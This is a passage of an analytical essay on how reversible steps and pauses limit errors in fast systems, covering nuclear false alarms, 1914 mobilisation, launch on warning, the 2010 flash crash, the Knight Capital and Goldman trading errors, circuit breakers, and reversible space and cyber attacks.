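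Until then, SAC had reacted to any indication of an attack. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) summarises the new rules, which made SAC wait until NORAD expressed enough confidence in the warning or the sensors confirmed it directly. The United States had thus added a check before a step that it could reverse within minutes. In his memorandum, Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one and would damage Soviet confidence in American control, which suggests why the check was worthwhile.

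### What stopped the errors

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged the data correctly and prevented "any irrevocable reaction". Reversibility and good judgement both helped, so the episode cannot show how much each contributed. No SAC bombers took off, so none had to be recalled.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The satellite seemed to be working properly, and procedure required the duty officer to report an attack. He instead reported the alarm as false, partly on instinct and partly because he thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles. His judgement stopped the error before anyone took even a reversible step.

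In January 1995, Russian forces went on full alert after a radar detected a Norwegian research rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin retrieved his launch codes. Russia reversed both steps when its satellites detected no further launches. In November 1961, the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) lost contact with its warning radar at Thule in Greenland and with NORAD at the same time, and ordered its alert force to prepare for take-off. The cause was a fault in a single telephone switch. The crew of a bomber already circling over Thule reached the radar station by radio, and SAC called off the alert. Preparing the bombers gave SAC time to check whether the US was under attack without committing it to launching an attack of its own.

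Judgement can also fail. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that an aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling Carter when the aide rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The correction came just within the reversal window. Some National Security Archive publications date the incident to 1979 and others to 1980.

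The historical record contains only false alarms that did not lead to nuclear war. If one had, there might be nobody left to study it. Even without that problem, decades without an accidental nuclear war are weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of going 60 years without such a war would still be about 55 per cent.

The timing of the alarms also helped the officers. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. When the radar at Thule registered the rising moon as dozens of missiles in October 1960, it helped that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

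Hart and Goldwater raised the opposite possibility, that officers might be unable to handle a real attack that followed false data. They noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts even after everyone knew the data were false. An enemy that could insert false data might therefore gain from a system that reacts harmlessly to errors, because the officers running it would learn to expect them.

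### The cost of keeping bombers ready

When the Air Force promised that there was no risk, it considered only the consequences of a false alarm, not accidents. The United States kept some bombers in the air day and night with nuclear weapons on board, because bombers on the ground might not take off in time.

In January 1961, a bomber lost a wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs, one of which hit the ground after five of its six safety devices had failed. In January 1966, another bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the countryside. Two years later, a bomber with four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule and contaminated the area. The United States ended its airborne alert the next day.

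Bombers on airborne alert could turn back from an attack, but a crash was irreversible. Keeping them in the air replaced a small risk of losing them in a surprise attack with a regular risk of accidents, which grew with the number of flights.

Grounding the bombers made SAC react more readily to false alarms, because crews on the runway might have only minutes to escape and had to start their engines at almost any warning. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off high alert. They now need up to 24 hours to get ready, which leaves ample time to check a warning, but a surprise attack could destroy them on the ground.

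### Alerts that an opponent can see

A false alarm may be over in half an hour, but the other side may still react to what it saw. Five days after the November 1979 alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser who thought the reply insulting, wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

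*Second false 'alert'* (The Press, New Zealand, 1980) reported that the Soviet news agency Tass claimed the world had been on the brink of nuclear war for several minutes during the June 1980 alarm. No chain reaction followed the alarm, but journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might start one after seeing an American alert in their own warning data. One official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

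Governments sometimes put their forces on alert as a signal to an adversary. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the United States put its forces around the world on a higher alert to discourage the Soviet Union from sending troops to Egypt. The Soviet Union did not respond with an alert of its own, so the United States had no new reason to stay ready and soon began to stand down easily.

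In November 1983, NATO was rehearsing the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer when the Soviet air force stopped most of its flights. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* quotes Leonard Perroots, then the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, who recalled that a photograph from 9 November showed fully armed fighters on alert in East Germany. Perroots advised against raising the American alert in response, and the exercise ended without incident.

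A presidential advisory board later concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). NATO's exercise and the Soviet alert were both reversible, but if Perroots had answered with another reversible step, each side would have seen the other preparing for war.

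In both 1973 and 1983, one side went on alert and the other did not respond. These cases suggest that a government can easily undo an alert when the other side does not respond. They offer little guidance on what happens when each side responds to the other, which is why people who study nuclear crises often study the summer of 1914.

### Was mobilisation irreversible in July 1914?

In 1914 the large European armies depended on mobilisation, which meant calling up reservists and moving them to the front by rail. It could multiply an army's strength within two weeks. In principle it was reversible, because reservists could go home. The historian A. J. P. Taylor nevertheless called the First World War a "war by timetable". On this view, the military plans triggered one another and overwhelmed the diplomats, who might otherwise have reached a settlement.

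According to Van Evera (1984), generals and ministers thought they had to hurry because they believed that attackers had a great advantage and that a rival could briefly mobilise in secret. In 1912 the Russians were horrified to discover that Austria had mobilised part of its army unnoticed. Russia's chief of staff warned in 1914 that his country could lose the war "before we had time to unsheath our sword". The French commander, Joseph Joffre, feared that a late start would leave France irreparably inferior.

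German mobilisation was especially hard to stop because the war plan required a surprise attack on the Belgian city of Liège. The invasion of France depended on the railway lines there, and the Germans wanted to seize the tunnels and bridges before the Belgians could prepare their defences. Mobilising therefore led almost directly to fighting. A plan that kept the army at the border would have made mobilisation much easier to reverse, even with the same soldiers and trains.

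The mobilisations of 1914 were slow by modern standards but fast for the people involved. Russia ordered general mobilisation at 6 p.m. on 30 July. Rumours reached Berlin late that night, and reliable confirmation arrived at 11.45 the next morning. Germany ordered its own preliminary measures 75 minutes later. Van Evera estimates that a country could gain at most two to four days by mobilising first. That was enough to matter if generals thought single days could decide the war, though the Prussian war minister seemed willing to start two or three days after Russia.

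At least one minister made a factual error. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, apparently believed that Russia could mobilise in secret, and was stunned when the German ambassador arrived with one of the red posters announcing the mobilisation. The historian Luigi Albertini thought this belief made Sazonov more willing to give the order.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the politicians of 1914 knew what mobilisation meant and accepted the risk, and he disputes the view that it made them lose control of events. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) sets out his reasons and the replies to them. Trachtenberg finds that the continental governments gave very little thought to the terms of a possible settlement, so there was hardly a peace process for the generals to overwhelm. He also argues that the danger of war pushed governments to compromise,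 as in Schelling's account of bargaining on the brink. In his view, Russian and French attempts to mislead others about their preparations show that both governments understood the danger.

Two other contributors criticise Trachtenberg without defending the timetable theory. Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited one against Serbia because it expected Russia to become too strong within a few years. On this view, the exact order of the mobilisations matters little. Stephen Schuker also holds Germany mainly responsible.

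Other work on the period also suggests that leaders' choices played a part. *War Planning* describes constantly changing plans and nervous participants who reversed decisions at the last minute and sometimes improvised major changes. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) describes the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, as taking a "calculated risk" on a local war in the Balkans, which failed partly because Russia mobilised.

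If Taylor was right, 1914 is strong evidence for the claim, because delaying mobilisation alone would have delayed the one step a government could not take back. If Trachtenberg or Copeland is right, the war mostly followed from deliberate decisions rather than errors, and a pause would have prevented it only if leaders had changed their minds during it. The second view seems more convincing, given how little any of the leaders tried to negotiate. But Russia's reversible mobilisation did help to trigger Germany's irreversible one.

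### Destroying a missile after launch

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so the physicist Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, proposed a system for destroying one's own missiles in flight. He pointed out that safety officers could already blow up test missiles and even the space shuttle's boosters, but not a nuclear missile launched by mistake. In a 1971 agreement with the Soviet Union, the United States had promised to make every effort to "render harmless or destroy" such a weapon.

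In Frankel's design, satellites or radars detect the launch and alert a control centre. Someone with the authority to order a launch decides whether this one was legitimate. If it was not, the centre sends a coded signal through a satellite to a receiver on the warhead, which destroys itself in space. The centre also tells the target country where the missile is, so that it can watch the destruction. Disarming the warhead without destroying it would be cheaper, but the target country might not believe it had been disarmed and might retaliate. Frankel calculated that the satellite's transmitter would need no more than 12 watts.

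An enemy might trigger the system and destroy missiles that the owner meant to fire. Frankel's first answer was to use a random number as the destruct code. A code of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the receiver accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy who guessed would have about a one in 43 million chance of success. Intercepting old codes would not help, because random codes can't be predicted from earlier ones. The owner could also change the codes regularly and divide them between several places to make them harder to steal.

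Frankel admitted that nobody could rule out espionage completely, so he added a second code that permanently switches off the destruct mechanism. Once a government had firmly decided on war, it could send this code, making a stolen destruct code useless to an enemy. The launch would no longer be the irreversible step, because the government could wait until it was certain before sending the second code.

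This addresses the fear of sabotage well, but it leaves two other problems. The system is not fail-safe, because a missile that receives no signal continues to its target. If the destruct signal failed as often as the "go" word did in 1958, five in every hundred missiles launched by mistake would still reach their targets. Engineers could instead make missiles destroy themselves unless they received permission to continue, but an enemy could then defeat them by jamming the signal.

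The other problem is that governments might launch more readily if they could abort. Frankel suggested that a president who launched on warning would gain about 20 minutes to find out whether the attack was real. He mentioned the objection that presidents might then "play chicken" with nuclear weapons, but thought it unrealistic. In the earlier example, though, a reliable abort command reduced the confidence needed for a launch from 83 per cent to less than 5 per cent. Launches on false alarms would therefore become more likely. The opponent would see real missiles coming and might fire back before learning that they were going to destroy themselves. The proposal makes more sense for a single stray missile than for a deliberate launch on uncertain evidence.

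In 2015, the Union of Concerned Scientists noted that American and Russian missiles had no self-destruct mechanism to stop a missile launched by mistake.

### Launch on warning

*Launching on warning* means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The option has had critics inside the US government from the beginning. In a 1979 memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), the White House official William Odom argued that the sensors were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would only hit empty Soviet silos. One official criticism from the Carter years was that a president could decide on retaliation within minutes but should not have to.

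Ronald Reagan's administration kept the option of launching under attack but adopted a policy of not relying on it irrevocably, while leaving Soviet planners unsure what the United States would do. It was trying to get some of the deterrent effect of an automatic response without committing to one. George W. Bush criticised the high alert as a candidate, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launching under attack, but neither changed the posture. Statements by Vladimir Putin in 2018 suggest that Russia has a similar posture.

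The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could pass on launch orders if nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with the leadership had been lost, though a few officers in a bunker had to take the final step. Such a system may reduce the pressure to launch on warning, because leaders need not fear that their deaths would prevent retaliation. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied Perimeter, was uneasy that it combined so much automation with so few people.

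Costlow (2024) defends the American posture in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, part of an exchange in October 2024. He argues that launching under attack is only one of the president's options, and that having this option deters an enemy because it might waste thousands of warheads on empty silos. He also lists safeguards against unauthorised launches, including commands that let one launch centre block an order from another.

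*The Author Responds* (von Hippel, 2024) argues that these safeguards address the wrong danger. Von Hippel, a physicist, worries that the president could properly authorise a launch because of a false warning, with less than ten minutes to decide and military advisers urging him to act. The safeguards would not stop this launch, because everyone would be following valid orders. Von Hippel has the stronger argument on this point, and the record supports him. On 3 June 1980, the duty officer ended the last conference 32 minutes after the first false display, slightly longer than a land-based missile needs to reach the United States. The officers involved had doubted the warning much sooner.

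The disagreement about deterrence is over what a president would lose by waiting. Von Hippel argues that about 1,000 warheads on submarines at sea would survive an attack and are enough to deter one. If so, a delay puts only the land-based missiles at risk, and he would get rid of those. He thinks the military insists on a quick launch because it wants a warhead for every target on its list.

The American alert posture has probably not changed in 2025 or 2026. Burr reports that since 1996 Congress has barred presidents from taking the missiles off alert on their own authority, so a change would need new legislation and would be unlikely to go unnoticed. Presidents seem to get very little practice in deciding whether to launch on warning. Von Hippel knows of only one exercise meant to train a president for this, in October 1977, and thinks there may never have been another.

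## Trading errors in financial markets

Stock exchanges have far more experience than armies do with machines making mistakes together at high speed. Regulators have published detailed accounts of the worst cases. Exchanges undid the mistaken trades in some of these cases but not in others, which allows a comparison between reversed and unreversed errors.

By 2010 the fastest US exchanges could accept an order, execute it and reply in less than a thousandth of a second. That September Mary Schapiro, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, said in *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* (Schapiro, 2010) that high-frequency firms accounted for more than half of all share trading and that one such firm could make over a million trades a day.

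### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Worries about Greek debt had pushed US share prices down by the early afternoon of 6 May 2010. At 2.42 p.m. the Dow Jones index was 3.9 per cent below the previous day's close. Over the next five minutes it lost another 573 points, taking its total fall to 9.2 per cent. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half, and ended the day down 3.2 per cent. These figures come from Schapiro's *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010).

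Investigators found no single trigger at first. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes a sudden shortage of buyers. Futures on the S&P 500 share index fell first, and shares followed. Many of the programs that normally offered to buy shares withdrew because their owners had set them to do so whenever an index moved abnormally. Stop-loss orders, which sell shares once the price drops below a chosen level, probably added to the selling. Where no real buyers remained, some shares sold for a penny, against placeholder bids that dealers had never expected anyone to accept. One stock opened above $40, sold for a penny and closed above $40.

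Many of these sales were errors in the strict sense. The sellers had set their programs to sell if the price was a sign of trouble, and would not have sold had they known that it wasn't. The errors were also strongly correlated, since thousands of programs were reacting to the same few prices.

Prices began to recover before any official had made a decision. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, software at the Chicago futures exchange paused trading in the index futures for five seconds. The software does this when the next trades would set off a chain of stop-loss orders and carry the price outside a preset range. The futures price rose after the pause, and share prices turned soon afterwards. The timing suggests that the pause gave buyers enough time to return, though they might have returned without it.

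It took exchange officials until the markets closed to agree to cancel every trade made between 2.40 and 3 p.m. at a price at least 60 per cent away from the last price before 2.40. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in 324 securities, about one in 850 of the more than 17 million trades the exchanges had handled between 2 and 3 p.m.

For a share priced at $40 at 2.40, the limit was $16, so a sale at $15 was cancelled, but a sale at $17 stood and the seller lost $23 a share for good. Schapiro estimated that the fall had triggered more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders. If each had sold at just 10 per cent below the closing price, they would have lost over $200 million in total. This was an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure. She told Marketplace (2011) that many more investors had sold at unreasonably low prices without getting their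 trades cancelled. The interviewer had heard from listeners who also faced large tax bills because of the forced sales.

The officials had reason not to cancel more trades, because a cancellation that repairs one error can create others. A trader who bought 1,000 of those shares at $15 might have sold them at $38 a few minutes later. If the exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale, he owes 1,000 shares he does not have. Buying them at $40 turns his $23,000 profit into a $2,000 loss. Each minute of delay adds more trades that depend on the mistaken ones, which is one reason exchange rules allow little time. Under rules that the SEC (2009) announced the year before the crash, an exchange generally had to start reviewing a suspect trade within 30 minutes and decide within another 30.

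### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs how this happened.

Knight had rewritten part of its order router, the software that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a marker that switched it on. The function had counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the function, so the eighth server kept sending orders after customers' orders were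 complete.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Staff had several chances to stop the faulty trading. An internal system sent them 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but it had not marked them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no system checked orders against that limit. Engineers looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which switched on the old function on those too.

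The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*. Knight Capital's trades had made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10 per cent, so the exchange let every trade stand in at least 31 of them.

It did so because the rules depend on the price of a trade and not on whether anyone intended it. Under the 2009 rules, an exchange could consider cancelling a trade only if its price was at least 3, 5 or 10 per cent away from the last price, with wider limits for cheaper shares. The exchanges had since set the limit at 30 per cent for an error affecting twenty or more stocks at once. Most of Knight's trades were at prices that looked normal to the people on the other side, who could not know that a broken program was sending the orders.

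Over the following weekend Knight asked the SEC for an exemption that would have undone more of the trades, and the SEC refused. "This was an error, by any definition this was an error," Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said in remarks carried by Lincoln Daily News (2012). A group of other financial firms rescued Knight by buying a large stake at about $1.50 a share. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports that shareholders lost 70 per cent of their equity, and that the SEC chairman refused the exemption because there was no good case to "socialize the losses" from one firm's mistakes.

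Her position makes sense even though it nearly destroyed the firm. Firms that could count on cancellation would have less reason to check their software, much as a president with a reliable abort command would have less reason to check a warning before launching.

### Why one error cost so much more than another

The two events differ in too many ways to compare directly. In 2010 thousands of investors sold at absurd prices, while in 2012 a single firm, Knight, traded at fairly ordinary ones. An error at Goldman Sachs in August 2013 is more like Knight's. A faulty setting turned the bank's conditional orders for share options into live orders, all priced at $1. The SEC found that about 1.5 million options contracts were traded within minutes of the market's opening.

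This time the exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices. According to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015), the SEC said Goldman lost $38 million and could have lost $500 million without those corrections.

| Event | How long it lasted | What exchanges undid | Loss that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | About 20 minutes | More than 20,000 trades in 324 securities | Perhaps over $200 million for individual investors with stop-loss orders |
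| Knight Capital, 2012 | About 45 minutes | Trades in 6 of 154 stocks | More than $460 million |
| Goldman Sachs, 2013 | Minutes | Many of the mistaken options trades | $38 million, instead of a possible $500 million |

The $500 million is a regulator's estimate of what Goldman would have lost if the trades had stood. If it is roughly right, reversing trades removed more than nine tenths of the damage. Both firms' systems were fast, and Goldman's error probably did its damage more quickly than Knight's. The two cases differed in whether someone with the authority to undo the trades was willing to do so in time.

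That depended on whether the mistake was visible. A uniform price of $1 presumably looked wrong to everyone, but Knight's purchase of an ordinary share at an ordinary price looked like any other. Any scheme that relies on undoing errors has this problem, because the other side has to be able to recognise them.

Speed still made Knight's losses worse. The SEC warned that fast automated orders can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". If the losses had built up evenly, stopping the system after five minutes would have kept them to about $51 million. This fits the weak form of the claim well, because speed multiplied the harm from trades that nobody would undo.

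### How halts and price bands work

Trading halts and price bands are meant to stop errors from accumulating, while cancelling a trade repairs an error after it has happened.

In June 2010 the SEC approved the first trading halts for individual shares, initially only for companies in the S&P 500 index. If a share's price fell 10 per cent within five minutes, its main exchange stopped trading in it and all the others had to stop too. Investors could still place and withdraw orders during the halt. After five minutes the main exchange looked for a single price at which to match the waiting orders, and normal trading resumed. The Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2010) says the purpose was to give investors time "to trade at rational prices".

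A halt of this kind would not have stopped trading in most securities during the flash crash, because about 86 per cent of them never fell as much as 10 per cent below their 2.40 pm price. The United States already had a halt for the whole market, but it required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, so a fall of 9.2 per cent did not trigger it.

Schapiro pointed out that under the new halts, one freak trade could stop all trading in a share for five minutes. She suggested price bands, which would prevent the freak trade and let other trading continue. But when bad news justifies a large fall in a company's share price, a full pause gives investors time to work out how far it should fall. She therefore wanted a mechanism with the advantages of both.

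US stock exchanges introduced price limits for individual shares in 2013. For a large company's share, software takes the average price over the past five minutes, say $40, and allows trades only within 5 per cent of it, between $38 and $42. Programs can trade at full speed within that band, but if the lowest price any seller will accept stays at $38 for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The exchanges thus slow down only suspicious trades, which they identify by price rather than by whether the trades could be undone.

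A pause may not work if only one exchange observes it. In May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange already had its own brake, which switched a share from automated trading to a slower auction when its price moved too far. Orders could go to faster exchanges instead. According to the CFTC and SEC, some people thought the brake worsened the fall by driving sellers to places with even fewer buyers, while others thought it attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The regulators had not settled this question when they required later halts to apply everywhere.

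Knight's error was an early test of the new rules. In a statement quoted in the law firm CMS's *SEC* (2012), Schapiro said that halts in individual stocks and clear rules on cancellation had helped to limit the error's impact. The halts protected other investors from extreme prices but did little for Knight, whose software could keep trading every stock whose price had not moved far enough to trigger a halt.

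### When traders see a halt coming

A trader who expects a trading halt may sell immediately for fear of being unable to sell later. If enough traders do this, prices fall faster and trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The best-known example is from China. From the start of January 2016, all share trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, rose or fell by 5 per cent, and the market closed for the day if the index moved by 7 per cent. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index had fallen 5 per cent by shortly after 1 p.m. After the pause, the loss reached 7 per cent in only about six minutes. On 7 January this took only a minute or two after the pause, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The Chinese regulator suspended the rule that evening.

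The design made a rush to sell likely, because once the first halt ended, sellers knew that another fall of two percentage points would lock them in until the next day. The US thresholds have been further apart since 2013, with temporary halts at 7 and 13 per cent and a closure for the day only at 20 per cent. In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, US share prices fell far enough to trigger the first halt on four days but never reached the second threshold.

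Neither case is conclusive. Chinese investors had other reasons to sell in January 2016, including a weakening currency and the expected end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, and prices kept falling that month without the rule in place. The magnet effect is hard to detect for a similar reason, because a price that has already fallen 4 per cent may well fall to 5 per cent whether or not that would trigger a halt.

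Theory gives some support to the worry that circuit breakers can destabilize prices. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) that traders who fear a halt may trade earlier, which can make prices more volatile. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and colleagues, finds a similar effect in a model of the whole market, where a price near the threshold is more likely to reach it because the threshold exists.

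The evidence from real trading is mixed. David Cho and colleagues (2003) studied daily price limits in Taiwan and found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit. Fear of being unable to sell should have produced the opposite pattern. David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into an auction lasting a few minutes.

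The Spanish result suggests that how much traders lose by being shut out matters more than whether there is a pause. A trader loses little by waiting a few minutes to trade again at a fair price, but may lose a great deal if locked in overnight. The five-second pause in Chicago gave traders almost no reason to hurry. Halts therefore seem most likely to backfire when they are long, predictable and expensive to be caught in. A military pause with those features would give a commander the same reason to hurry if he expected to lose his missiles while waiting.

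### What carries over to conflict

Scharre based his argument about a flash war on the 2010 flash crash. After that crash, the exchanges could cancel 20,000 trades because everyone who traded on them had accepted their rules and the SEC backed those rules. Two warring states, however, have no such authority above them to help them recover.

Exchanges also keep a shared record of the time and price of every trade. Regulators still found it an enormous job to reconstruct the crash, even with co-operative firms and no reason to suspect forged data. Two states in a crisis would each have their own sensor data and would hide much of it from the other.

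The third advantage of markets is that the losses are in money, which can be returned. Knight's loss was largely other people's gain, and a different regulator could have transferred the money back, whereas no payment can bring back a sunk ship and its crew. Strangers also have a financial reason to repair the damage, since anyone who bought a $40 share for $20 during the crash stood to profit as the price recovered. In a military crisis the incentive may be the opposite, because a rival can gain by pressing on while the other side is confused.

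For these reasons, the market's quick recovery in 2010 is poor evidence that a fast military exchange would correct itself. The lessons about a single operator's own systems are more useful, because the operator can apply them without an opponent's consent. Knight needed a way to disconnect its router before anyone understood the fault, and a state could build a similar cutoff into its drones.

Such a stop should be triggered by the total as well as by individual steps. Each of Knight's orders was small and looked valid, so a check on single orders would have passed most of them. The SEC faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it, and for not linking the firm's overall financial limits to an automatic stop. A military system could likewise stop when it had sent out more aircraft than anyone had ordered, even if each flight was reversible.

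Rival states could also agree in advance, as exchanges do, on what counts as an obvious mistake. An unarmed drone that crosses a border alone and turns back within ten minutes might qualify. No regulator would enforce the agreement and either side could abuse it, but it would give the officers on duty a reason to wait before shooting.

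## Weapons with reversible effects in space and cyberspace

The US Defense Department wrote in its 2018 manual on cyberspace operations that reversible effects, which its own forces can recall, repair or stop, "may represent a lower risk of undesired consequences, including discovery or retaliation". *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?*, Fischerkeller's 2022 brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, calls this a dangerous presumption because it ignores whether the two sides are already in a crisis.

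Armed forces regularly use weapons with reversible effects against satellites and computer networks, so the presumption can be checked against past use, although much of the record is secret.

### Jamming, dazzling and debris

A jammer drowns out a radio signal with noise. *Counterspace Weapons 101* (2019), an overview from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls jamming completely reversible. A laser can dazzle a satellite's camera temporarily or blind it permanently. A missile destroys the satellite and leaves debris that may hit others.

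Governments use reversible methods far more than irreversible ones. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers 13 countries that are developing ways to attack satellites, and finds that only non-destructive methods are in use in active conflicts. According to SpaceQ, a trade publication, these are electronic warfare, such as jamming, and cyberattacks. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) describes the jamming of satellite navigation as rampant. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) counts 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the war in Ukraine between February 2022 and March 2025, or about one a week.

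| Attack | Can anyone undo the effect? | Publicly known use |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming a signal | Yes, by switching off the jammer | Common in current wars |
| Spoofing (sending a false signal) | Usually, unless it has already led to damage | Common in current wars |
| Dazzling a camera with a laser | Yes, its sight returns | Reported over China in 2006 |
| Blinding a camera with a laser | No | Claimed by China in 2005, never confirmed |
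| Sending a burst of microwaves into the electronics | Depends on the damage, which the attacker may not control | None in current wars |
| Hitting a satellite with a missile | No | Only against a country's own satellites |

Only the United States, Russia, China and India have carried out destructive anti-satellite tests. The tests produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 were still in orbit in the Secure World Foundation's latest count, down from 2,920 in its *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*. How long debris stays in orbit depends mostly on altitude. When China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in 2007, it created about 3,000 trackable pieces of debris, which still endangered other satellites 15 years later. The United States shot down a satellite in a much lower orbit in 2008, and most of the debris left orbit within a week.

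Governments may avoid missiles for reasons other than fear of escalation. Jammers are easier to get and harder to trace, and a country that fills an orbit with debris endangers its own satellites. The four countries with destructive anti-satellite weapons also haven't fought a major war against each other since they built them, and they may use them if they do. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026), the missile that China tested in 2007 has since become an operational system.

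It can also be hard for either side to tell whether an attack is reversible. The same laser may dazzle a satellite's camera temporarily or blind it permanently, and CSIS notes that only the operator can tell whether the attack worked. If the operator says nothing, the attacker doesn't learn whether it has done permanent damage. At first, the operator knows only that the camera has stopped working.

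Briefly interrupting a missile-detection satellite can matter a great deal. If someone had dazzled the American satellites for ten minutes during the false alarm of 3 June 1980, the officers on duty would have lost one of their best reasons for doubting the alarm. Ten minutes is about half the time a president has to respond to a land-based missile. In the earlier formula, a reversible attack on a sensor lowers the rate at which people repair other errors.

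A satellite's manoeuvres can look threatening even if it touches nothing. In the CSIS panel discussion *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), Clayton Swope of CSIS said he worries most about satellites in low orbit that share another satellite's orbital plane, because they need little fuel to reach it and ordinary satellites have no reason to be there. The satellite can move away again, like the redeployed troops on Kahn's escalation ladder, but its owner may already have signalled an ability to attack.

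### Cyberattacks that the attacker can repair

Data are easier to restore than buildings, because a correct copy can replace a damaged one. *Towards Reversible Cyberattacks* (Rowe, 2010) therefore proposes that armed forces design cyberattacks whose damage they can repair. The attacker would keep whatever it needs for the repair, or leave it with a neutral party such as the United Nations. The neutral party could then restore both countries' systems in alternating stages, so that neither gained much of an advantage.

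Victims can often restore data from their own backups, but this takes time and trained staff. Rowe, who worked at the US Naval Postgraduate School, thought that an attacker who had planned the repair could do it faster. The attacker could also partly undo an attack that turned out too strong, even during the war. He saw several incentives to use reversible attacks. A state that had to pay reparations would pay less, and an opponent who wanted to respond in kind might feel obliged to use reversible attacks too, to avoid appearing to escalate.

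The proposal sets three conditions. The attacker has to hit its target precisely, the victim has to be able to identify the attacker, and the attacker has to be able to carry out the repair in time.

Precise cyberattacks are difficult because computer systems are complicated and connected. Malicious code can spread by itself, and a network that serves an army may also serve civilians. During the cyberattacks that accompanied Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008, some Georgian websites moved to another country. An attacker who followed them there would have been attacking computers in a state that was not at war. People also make mistakes. In 2022 a pro-Russian group called for an attack on a Finnish satellite company working for Ukraine, but Samson and Brett report that the web address it gave out belonged to the European Space Agency.

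The victim of a reversible cyberattack needs to know who attacked, because the attacker knows best how to reverse the damage. Rowe suggests that attackers sign their attacks digitally, and argues that a responsible country would want to be identifiable. But a government that signs an attack also tells the victim whom to retaliate against, and can no longer plausibly deny responsibility. Secrecy is one of the main attractions of a cyberattack, so few governments are likely to sign theirs.

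Even a sensible defensive reaction by the victim can prevent an attack from being reversed in time. The victim may disconnect its computers, which stops the attacker from reaching them to make repairs, or load the wrong backup and leave a mixture of programs that no longer work together. Orders to stop may also arrive late. Rowe thought that if Georgia had surrendered halfway through, the attacks would probably have continued for quite a while because the attackers had coordinated them in advance.

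### What a repair cannot restore

Even a perfect repair cannot recover the opportunities people lost while they were without their data. Most of the attacks on Georgia overloaded or defaced websites, which their owners could repair fairly easily once the attacks ended. Until then, the government could not use the sites to tell citizens what to do during the invasion. Rowe counts such lost opportunities as permanent damage. He also gives the example of a patient on a computer-controlled respirator, who may die if an attack delays the computer.

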